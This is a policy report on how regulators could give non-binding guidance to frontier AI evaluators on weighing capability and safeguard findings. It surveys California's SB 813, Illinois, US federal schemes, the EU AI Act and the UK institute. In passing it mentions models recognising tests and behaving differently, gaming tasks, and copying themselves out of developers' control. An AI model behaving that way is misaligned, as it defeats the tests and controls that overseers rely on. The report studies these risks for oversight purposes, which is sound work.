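# Non-binding guidance for the bodies that assess frontier AI models before release

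## What evaluators judge and what weighting guidance does

Weighting guidance is a regulator's non-binding statement of how much each part of an AI safety assessment should count in the assessor's conclusion. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Laws set the threshold for "frontier" in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, sets it at one year behind the state of the art.

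A regulator would address such guidance to evaluators, which are public or private bodies, independent of the developer, that assess a frontier model or its safeguards and report a conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government evaluator. Among nonprofits, METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio tests them on dangerous biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent AI checks, counts a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

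An evaluator may find that a model is very good at breaking into computers and also that the safeguards around it are strong. No test result settles which finding should carry more weight, so the evaluator has to decide. A regulator can use guidance to steer that decision while leaving the evaluator free to decide otherwise and give reasons.

### What an assessment contains

Developers typically assess what a new model can do and then whether their mitigations keep the resulting risk down, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that the large AI developers set up. Outside evaluators can help with both assessments.

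In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and grades its responses. A cyber test might ask for working attack code, and a biology test might ask for help with a laboratory procedure. Evaluators who want to know the upper limit of a model's abilities need a version without its protections. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get one. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or let the evaluator switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Related tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user.

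In safeguard tests, evaluators turn the protections back on and try to get past them. The results depend heavily on the effort put into the attack, since a filter that stops a casual attempt may not stop an expert who spends a week on it.

To review a developer's practices, evaluators read release checklists, incident reports and records of past decisions, and they interview staff to learn whether the company does what its policies require. Such reviews are still uncommon. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments concentrated on models' capabilities and tendencies, with comparatively little on governance or safety culture.

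### Measuring, weighing and deciding

Evaluators assess a model on a set of criteria and give it a score for how well it does on each. A criterion's weight is how much its score counts in the conclusion. Producing the scores is called measurement, and combining them into a conclusion is called weighing. Acting on the conclusion, by releasing the model or holding it back, is a separate job.

A developer that tests its own model measures, weighs the results and decides on release itself, which makes the three steps hard to tell apart. Outside evaluators always measure and often weigh, but rarely decide. SecureBio describes its work as giving reliable information about a model to decision-makers, who for now are usually the developers. A regulator could take over that role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a "release gate" at which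 a regulator would authorise risky models based on independent tests, or send the company back for more tests or better mitigations. Somebody would still have to judge whether the results, taken together, show that a model is "acceptably safe".

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives two example conclusions that show how an auditor can move from measuring to weighing. In the first, an auditor reports finding no evidence, after three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which stays close to the measurements. In the second, the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. To reach that conclusion, the auditor must have weighed capabilities against safeguards, and one risk against another.

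Suppose two evaluators test the same model with the same access and get identical results. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a simulated company network in a third of its attempts. With them on, it refuses nearly every request to help with an attack, although a skilled team found a phrasing that worked after four days. The developer monitors accounts closely and fixed the gap within a day of hearing about it. The first evaluator advises against release because safeguards fail and anyone who stole the model could run it without them, so it thinks the model's capability without safeguards should count most. The second evaluator accepts the same results but finds release acceptable, because customers will only use the model with its safeguards on, the one known gap took experts to find, and the developer fixed it quickly.

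Brundage and colleagues offer an argument for each side. They write that strong controls around a model may keep the risk low even where its raw capabilities are worrying, but they warn that those controls become irrelevant once someone steals the model. They also say that auditors make a mistake, a form of what they call abstraction error, when they give too much weight to findings about single components and too little to how the components work together in the company. A disagreement over weights can therefore come from a mistake rather than from taste. But both evaluators in the example could avoid that mistake and still disagree, because they differ over how likely a theft is and how much an unlikely disaster should count.

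Developers also make judgments before any score exists. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that they decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Weighting guidance would go further and recommend an answer.

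### Why the results leave so much open

Better science would narrow the gap between the two evaluators. If tests could show how often a released model would contribute to a real attack, both could compare that figure with an agreed limit. Evaluators say tests cannot do this yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from a model to a system built around it and then to several systems acting together, because each step adds sources of variation.

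How reliable an evaluation score is depends partly on the evaluator's access to the model. Evaluators with black-box access can send prompts and read answers but cannot look inside the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that such sampling cannot cover all possible inputs, so the result depends on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's capabilities. Evaluators may miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or, if they are short of time or context, overstate one (a false positive). Grey-box access, which includes some of the model's internal signals and the chance to train it further on the evaluator's own data, gives a more reliable upper limit on its capabilities. White-box access, which shows all of the internals, gives the most accurate picture but also exposes the most of the developer's secrets.

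Evaluators also have little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, narrowed its work to fit, and then received four. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses. But over 20 business days, a developer may change the model so much that the version tested is no longer the one it releases.

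Even an accurate score describes only one configuration. A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues conclude that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to be reported with the conditions under which it holds.

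Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could undermine the evidential value of tests for deception in particular. An evaluator learns something when a model behaves badly in a test, but much less when it behaves well and may have recognised the test. There is no agreed figure for how much less.

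The results still have value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that they are among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Both men are judging how far to trust imperfect evidence. An evaluator has to do the same for every score, asking how serious the finding would be if true and how far the test supports it. A poor cyber score from four days of prompting should not count the same as one from four months inside the company.

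### Grading the confidence, and protecting the judgment

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest attempt so far to rate confidence in assessments on a common scale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify companies' safety claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company, not only one model. Each audit would carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL).

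| Level | Time | Typical access | What an audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
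| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full organisational access for several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques |

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, and they want the few leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000–\$600,000 and that auditing at the highest level would cost several million dollars a year.

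An assurance level indicates how sure an auditor is of a finding, but not how much weight the finding should carry. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's defences against theft are poor and still have to decide whether that outweighs good results elsewhere. The proposal calls for predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, while acknowledging that no generally accepted and detailed set exists. It also calls for auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and thresholds for success, so that immature methods do not become fixed requirements. Optional guidance on weights would be a compromise between these competing aims, since it would give auditors a common starting point from which they could depart.

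An evaluator that is free to decide how much each result counts can use that freedom to favor the company it is assessing. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member described the same "soft pressure" to a California Senate hearing. An evaluator that wanted to please a client could give an unfavorable score slightly less weight without falsifying it, and outsiders who couldn't see the weights would have trouble noticing.

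The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) addresses this pressure. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the open letter in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
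- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another and from those of employees.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues regardless of them.
- Evaluators get the access that senior employees have for comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

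The first embedded arrangement is already hard to reconcile with the condition on independence, because Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which, NPR reports, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. The condition on differing conclusions is the most relevant to weighting. If two embedded evaluators publish their disagreement, readers can begin to see whether they measured different things or weighed the same things differently.

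### What sets weighting guidance apart

Guidance on weights is easy to confuse with several neighbours that regulators and evaluators already use.

A binding rule removes an evaluator's choice. California's new law on AI auditors, for example, specifies what every covered audit report must include, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. A legislature could set a weight in the same way, such as by requiring evaluators to fail any model above a certain cyber score. An evaluator that ignored this requirement would break the law, whereas it can depart from non-binding guidance if it explains why.

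Technical standards mostly concern whether an evaluation was done properly. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for access, time and conflicts of interest. The two evaluators in the example could both comply fully with it and still reach opposite conclusions. A standard may be as optional as guidance, so the two differ in what they cover.

A test protocol is narrower still. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers only measurement: choosing an automated test, writing its code, running it and debugging it.

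The White House has informally asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, but it does not plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Without those details, outside evaluators cannot follow the framework or give reasons for departing from it.

### Has any regulator issued weights?

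As of late November 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have issued explicit weights for frontier-model evaluators to use. The White House framework may contain some, but outsiders cannot check.

The nearest thing to such guidance comes from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In July 2026 it presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores concern an evaluator's qualifications and independence from the developer. They could affect how far the AI Office trusts the evaluator's findings, but the evaluator would still have to decide without guidance how much a bad cyber result counts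 against good safeguards.

Other official guidance is limited to measurement and reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), encourages evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations, the auditors that the state will designate as expert in AI risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November 2026 the governor's expert panel recommended that the state also set standards for safety, security and transparency, but the legislature has not yet taken this up.

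## Where a regulator can attach guidance today

A regulator can steer evaluators only if it has some connection to them, such as licensing them, hiring them or writing the standards they apply. The effect of its advice then depends on how their conclusions are used. If an official can block a model after a bad report, advice on how to weigh the findings could change what reaches the public. But a developer that is free to ignore the report can also ignore how its findings were weighed.

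Existing and proposed systems differ in who evaluates the model, who decides on release, what power the regulator has over the evaluator, and at which step advice on weights could enter. California is a good place to start because it has just passed a law about evaluators and has yet to write most of the details.

### California's law on evaluators

California regulates frontier developers mainly through SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they handle severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law is based on the idea that companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify what the companies claim about them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The developer decides when to release a model.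 According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July 2026, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The final law does not include that requirement.

Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (Chapter 179), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a May 2027 deadline for the agency's criteria; SB 813 itself allowed until 1 January 2028.

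Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. That sounds more like an accounting firm than like METR, but a later clause lets an IVO register without doing compliance audits, so a group that only tests models could probably qualify.

The agency could first bring up weights when an organisation applies, since every applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. How an evaluator combines its results is plausibly part of its methodology, so the agency could publish suggested weights with the application form and ask each applicant to adopt them or describe its own. An evaluator that files its weights before a developer hires it cannot quietly adjust them to please that client. But one application covers every model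 the organisation will assess, and weights that suit a chatbot may not suit an agent that runs code on its own. The evaluator would still need room to depart from the weights it filed in a particular case.

The agency then decides who qualifies. It must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risks and identify the metrics behind its assessments, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, and it must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The law does not require the same freedom from the state, so it would not stop the agency from advising IVOs on how to reach their conclusions. If the agency refused to designate anyone who rejected its weights, it would be going beyond advice and making the weights a condition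 of designation.

These criteria all refer to a model "in operation", and the law does not require an assessment before release. An IVO could carry one out only if a developer invited it to.

The agency must publish its criteria and review them regularly. It must also post a notice that publishing them does not endorse any AI system. The same notice would be useful next to a set of weights, because a developer whose model did well under them might otherwise advertise the result as state approval. The agency must convene working groups on the criteria and on which standards to recognise, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups are the obvious place to debate weights, although some members will work for companies that the weights would affect.

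SB 813 also tells the agency to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must account for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or objectivity, and "failures to adhere to appropriate standards". The law does not define an appropriate standard. If the agency's suggested weights counted as one, an evaluator might fear losing its designation for using different weights, and the guidance would become binding in practice. The agency could avoid this by stating that it will never suspend an evaluator for departing from the guidance if the evaluator gives reasons. It could still treat a missing departure record, the evaluator's written account of what it changed and why, as poor documentation.

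Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methodologies and include any changes to the information in its application. An IVO that put its weights in the application would therefore have to report a change to them. An IVO may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. If the agency publishes its criteria on the last permitted day and designates its first IVO at once, no report will be due before May 2028.

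The biggest limit on all of this is that the law doesn't require any company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the framework as voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office. A developer that expects an unfavorable conclusion from one IVO can try another, choose an evaluator without a designation, or hire no evaluator.

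In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it is relevant, though not conclusive, that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813. If the state's weights qualified as part of such a standard, developers would have a reason to prefer evaluators who used them. Optional guidance would then have some influence on a voluntary system without any order from the agency.

### The standards California left out

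The law could have given the state a much clearer role in weighing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive drafts, shows that the bill began as a proposal on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a plan for private AI certifiers.

In that version, the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted a plan covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that copy themselves out of a company's control. It would have certified models against its own requirements and withdrawn the certificate from any model that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, a certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defense, which is a legal ground for avoiding liability.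 A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut.

The weight each certifier privately gave to safeguards and capabilities would have had legal consequences under this plan. A certifier that let strong safeguards offset alarming capabilities could have protected a developer from a lawsuit that the developer would have faced under a stricter certifier. The Attorney General was to set minimum requirements for the certifiers' plans, and those requirements could have included guidance on weighting.

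By July 2026 the bill had changed again. A seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have written the standards that auditors apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have tested whether a system meets state requirements. An advanced safety standard, which IVOs would have specialised in applying, would have tested whether it goes substantially beyond them.

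The commission had to include criteria in the advanced standard on foreseeable risks, the adequacy of the measures against them, and the developer's internal protocols. It also had to include a criterion on whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the system's purpose, its likely uses and misuses, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. An evaluator has to weigh the other criteria to apply this last one, so the commission would have had good reason to explain how to weigh them. The bill would also have let the commission run voluntary pilots to see whether its standards worked.

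The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not make clear whether the standards were advisory guidance, de facto regulatory benchmarks, or preconditions for complying with other laws. It also doubted that seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. Omidyar Network, which supported the bill, called the framework voluntary and said the state would set the desired outcomes while accredited experts would verify whether systems achieved them. The committee suggested that the bill's author might put the standards through the state's formal rulemaking process, with public notice and comment.

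The Chamber's objection had some merit, because companies may not know what will happen if they ignore a standard that is labeled voluntary in a bill. But in 2025 the Chamber and three technology trade groups had also asked for standards. They opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing had no comprehensive ones, and they wanted auditors to be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals".

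The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. The agency has to choose competent evaluators, who use their own methods. When it writes its criteria, it must consider existing standards, which the working groups help identify, but it has no duty to write a standard for how much risk is appropriate. It could probably still publish optional weights as part of its criteria, though a commission with a mandate to define appropriate risk would have had clearer authority to do so.

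### What California may do next

In his September order, Newsom also asked the agency for advice on changing the state's AI laws, including whether IVOs should work inside developers' offices and whether they should verify developers' safety frameworks against standards that an IVO itself finds adequate. The wording of the second question would have let the IVOs choose the standard.

The panel responded in November with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", that would give the state a larger role. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and AI companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures,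 carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and that the panel wants the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies itself.

These proposals have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will take office after that. Any bill that made evaluation compulsory would have to change the clause in SB 813 that lets developers go without an IVO.

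If California adopted the recommendations, weighting guidance would fit naturally at the step where IVOs turn state standards into test procedures. If a standard required that a model pose no unreasonable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, an IVO would have to choose tests and decide what combination of results meets the standard, and the state could suggest how. Because regulators would receive the unredacted findings, they could apply their own weights to the same results and see whether the conclusion changed. Under SB 813 as it stands, the agency receives only a yearly summary of methods.

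A company that picks its own evaluator can look for one whose weights favor its model. If the state assigned evaluators instead, companies would lose that choice, and which IVO's weights applied to them would be a matter of luck. Companies might then want common weights more than they do now.

The report also recommends that officials be able to halt a model immediately, including one that may already be in use, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The order would take effect while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The governor's summary lists no approval that a developer would need before an ordinary release.

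### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois modeled SB 315 on California's SB 53 and added the annual audit that California had dropped. The bill, as the state legislature passed it in May 2026, covers developers of large frontier models with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report any material deviations and the reasons for them, a detailed assessment of internal controls, the audit's methodology and any conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

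The auditor assesses compliance, so a developer could pass even if its model is dangerous. The words "substantially" and "material" require the auditor to use judgment. For example, an auditor who finds that a company tested thoroughly for biological risks but skipped a planned cyber test has to decide how much the omission matters. Illinois also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so state officials could publish advice on materiality and hope that auditors come to treat it as best practice. The committee's account doesn't mention a state licence for these auditors. If there is none, Illinois would have less power over them than California has over its IVOs. However, Illinois developers cannot decline the audit.

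The only federal pre-release review in operation is the White House's voluntary 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. The government assesses the models itself, and the developer still decides whether to release them. The government could include weights in the instructions to its own testers, but they would not reach outside evaluators while the framework stays unpublished.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the companies even more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. That person could suggest weights to the auditors but would have no legal power over them or over a release.

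Two proposals from June 2026 would create stronger links between regulators and assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, under which a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to verify their compliance twice a year and assess whether their safety frameworks and mitigations were adequate. The center would set standards of practice for IVOs, receive their results, and suspend or revoke their licenses. It would also issue guidelines and voluntary standards on security. The center would be unusually well placed to offer optional guidance on weighting, since it would see the results of every audit and could compare how different IVOs had reached their conclusions. But because it could suspend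 or revoke their licenses, IVOs would find it hard to treat its advice as optional. Congress had not passed the draft by late November.

Anthropic published its own framework for federal legislation in the same month. Under it, developers of advanced models would regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, with access to the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether the report was rigorous and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's overall assessment of each type of risk. The government would publish standards for evaluators and explore a system for licensing them.

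This design makes it easier to see how the developer and the evaluator weighed the evidence. The developer publishes its conclusion on each risk and the evaluator publishes any disagreement, so a reader can ask whether the two had different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently. A regulator could ask evaluators to answer that question in every review. Because each type of risk gets its own conclusion, guidance would also have less to cover. It would cover how to weigh capabilities against safeguards within cyber risk, for example, but could omit how cyber risk compares with biological risk.

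Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay that accompanied the framework. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory third-party testing for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model fell short of high safety standards, he wanted its release "blocked or reversed". Someone would then have to decide whether a model that does well in three areas and badly in the fourth falls short. Because a release could depend on that decision, there would be much more pressure than under SB 813 to turn optional weights into a binding rule.

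### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has more power to act on an evaluation than any American body has today. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models). It may appoint independent experts to evaluate on its behalf and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026.

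This is still a power to intervene, because a developer does not need the Commission's permission before an ordinary release. But an evaluator's conclusion can lead directly to an order. When the Commission appoints the experts, it can also set their task, and it could include suggested weights in their instructions while allowing them to depart from those weights. Experts who wanted another appointment might hesitate to do so, since the Commission would have written the weights and would also read the conclusion. That is a reason to ask them for the individual scores as well as the overall judgment.

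The EU's Code of Practice instead puts the developer in charge of the evaluation. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to go ahead.

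The AI Office's proposed scores for external evaluators would affect whom developers hire under the code. The Office could add advice on how those evaluators should weigh their results. It does not license evaluators, but it supervises the developers who hire them, and a developer may prefer an evaluator whose method the Office has described as sensible. Evaluators could therefore feel pressure to follow the advice. To keep it optional, the Office would need to assure both developers and evaluators that it will not hold it against them if an evaluator departs from the advice and gives reasons.

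The UK's AI Security Institute depends on access that developers grant voluntarily. It has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The institute could adopt weights for its own staff now, without new legislation. It could also publish them for private evaluators, who would be free to ignore them. Its influence would come from its technical reputation and from having tested many of the same models.

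### Release gates and advice

No system now in force works like the release gate Belfield sketched, where the developer must wait for a regulator's approval. Amodei's proposal comes closest. The table lists the systems by what authorities could do after a bad evaluation, from blocking a release to giving advice.

| System and status in late November 2026 | Who evaluates | Who decides on release | Regulator's power over the evaluator | Where weights could enter | Gate or advice |
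|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal (June 2026) | Qualified third parties | Government could block or reverse it | Standards, possibly licences | The safety standard for release | Gate, proposed only |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 (in force) | Commission or experts it appoints | Developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Appoints experts and sets their task | Instructions to experts | Power to intervene; no routine gate |
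| California's November recommendations (proposal) | Licensed IVOs | Developer, but the state could order an emergency shutdown | Licence, revocation, possibly assignment | Turning state standards into tests | Compulsory evaluation and emergency power |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Licensed IVOs | Developer | Licence, standards of practice, suspension | The federal center's voluntary standards | Compulsory audit |
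| Illinois SB 315 (terms as passed in May 2026) | Third-party auditors | Developer | None by licence; state can read the reports | Advice on what is "material" | Compulsory audit |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | External evaluators the developer chooses | Developer | Indirect, through the developer | AI Office advice on evaluators | Advice to the developer |
| California SB 813 (signed; criteria due by 1 May 2027) | Designated IVOs, if the developer wants one | Developer | Designation and suspension | Applications, published criteria, annual reports | Advice, with some relevance in court |
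| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Federal government | Developer | Direct, over its own testers | Internal instructions | Advice |
| UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | The institute | Developer | Direct, over its own staff | Internal method or published advice | Advice |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | External auditors | Developer | None in law | Suggestions from the overseer | Advice |

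## Choosing between a rule, guidance and silence

A regulator that has a view on how evaluators should weigh their findings can write it into a binding rule, publish it as guidance, or say nothing. An agency can make binding rules only where the legislature has given it the power. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such power, so it can only publish guidance or say nothing.

| | Binding rule | Non-binding guidance | No statement |
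|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Often a year or more | Potentially weeks | Evaluators can change weights at any time |
| Consistency between evaluators | Highest, though their scores may still differ | Depends on how many follow it | Lowest |
| Fit to unusual models | Poor, unless the rule has exemptions | Evaluators can depart from it | Evaluators adapt as they see fit |
| Accountability | The regulator answers for the weight, if necessary in court | Regulator and evaluator share responsibility, and each may blame the other | The evaluator answers alone, with no public benchmark to judge it by |
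| Cost of a wrong weight | Every evaluator repeats the error | Followers repeat it, others can correct it | Errors vary and are hard to see |

The US Department of Transportation proposed a rule about its own procedures, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in May 2025. The rule received 18 comments, most of them supportive, and took effect in May 2026. A contested rule on cyber weights would probably take longer, and the models it was written for might be out of date by then. Guidance can be slow too. In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2000) noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had circulated a first draft of its guidance on pollution monitoring four years before the final version.

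A wrong weight can change whether a model passes. Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with higher scores for safer results, and require a combined score of at least 60. A model that is very good at cyberattacks gets 20 for capability and 90 for safeguards. It passes with a combined score of 69 if capability has 30 percent of the weight, but fails with 55 if capability has 50 percent. The result changes at about 43 percent.

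Suppose the right weight for capability is 50 percent, because theft of the model is more likely than the regulator thinks, but the regulator has chosen 30. Under a rule, every evaluator would pass this model, and their agreement would make the error harder to notice. Under guidance, an evaluator that saw the risk of theft could use 50 percent and explain why, and several such departures would give the regulator a reason to reconsider the weight. If the regulator had said nothing, some evaluators would choose a good weight and others a bad one, and the developer could look for an evaluator that gave capability less than 43 percent.

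The argument reverses if the regulator knows better than the evaluators. A binding weight of 50 percent would stop a lenient evaluator from passing the model, and guidance would not. The choice depends on how much the regulator trusts its own judgment compared with theirs, and on how far it trusts them to resist pressure from developers. For most weights, the evidence is too weak for a regulator to be that confident, which favors guidance. A rule makes more sense for a floor, a minimum score that high scores elsewhere cannot offset, because evaluators could ignore a floor set only in guidance.

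### How American courts tell guidance from a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency making a rule must normally publish a notice, take public comments and issue a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, as the teaching note in Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* explains. The act exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy, in which it explains how it plans to use its discretion. Suggested weights would usually be a policy statement, since the statute rarely contains a weight to interpret. But an agency cannot claim the exemption just by giving a rule one of these labels.

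The leading test comes from *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that contaminates corn. Producers who sold corn above that level risked enforcement. The FDA called the level a non-binding statement of its enforcement policy, but organisations and citizens sued because the agency had skipped notice and comment.

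Under the judges' two criteria, a policy statement must not impose rights or obligations in the present, and it must leave the agency and its officials genuinely free to use their discretion. The judges gave some weight to the FDA's own label but much more to the FDA's wording, and noted that earlier cases had depended on the choice between "will" and "may". The FDA's regulations described the action level as defining when food "will be deemed to be adulterated". The agency also expected producers to obtain exceptions, which would be unnecessary if the action level were only advice.

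The FDA would still have had to prove in court that a particular shipment was adulterated, which counted in its favor. But its lawyers conceded that it could hardly prosecute anyone for shipping corn below 20 parts per billion. The judges concluded that the FDA had bound itself, and they struck down the action level. An AI agency could make the same mistake by promising to accept every report that used its suggested weights. It would give up its own discretion, even though evaluators kept theirs.

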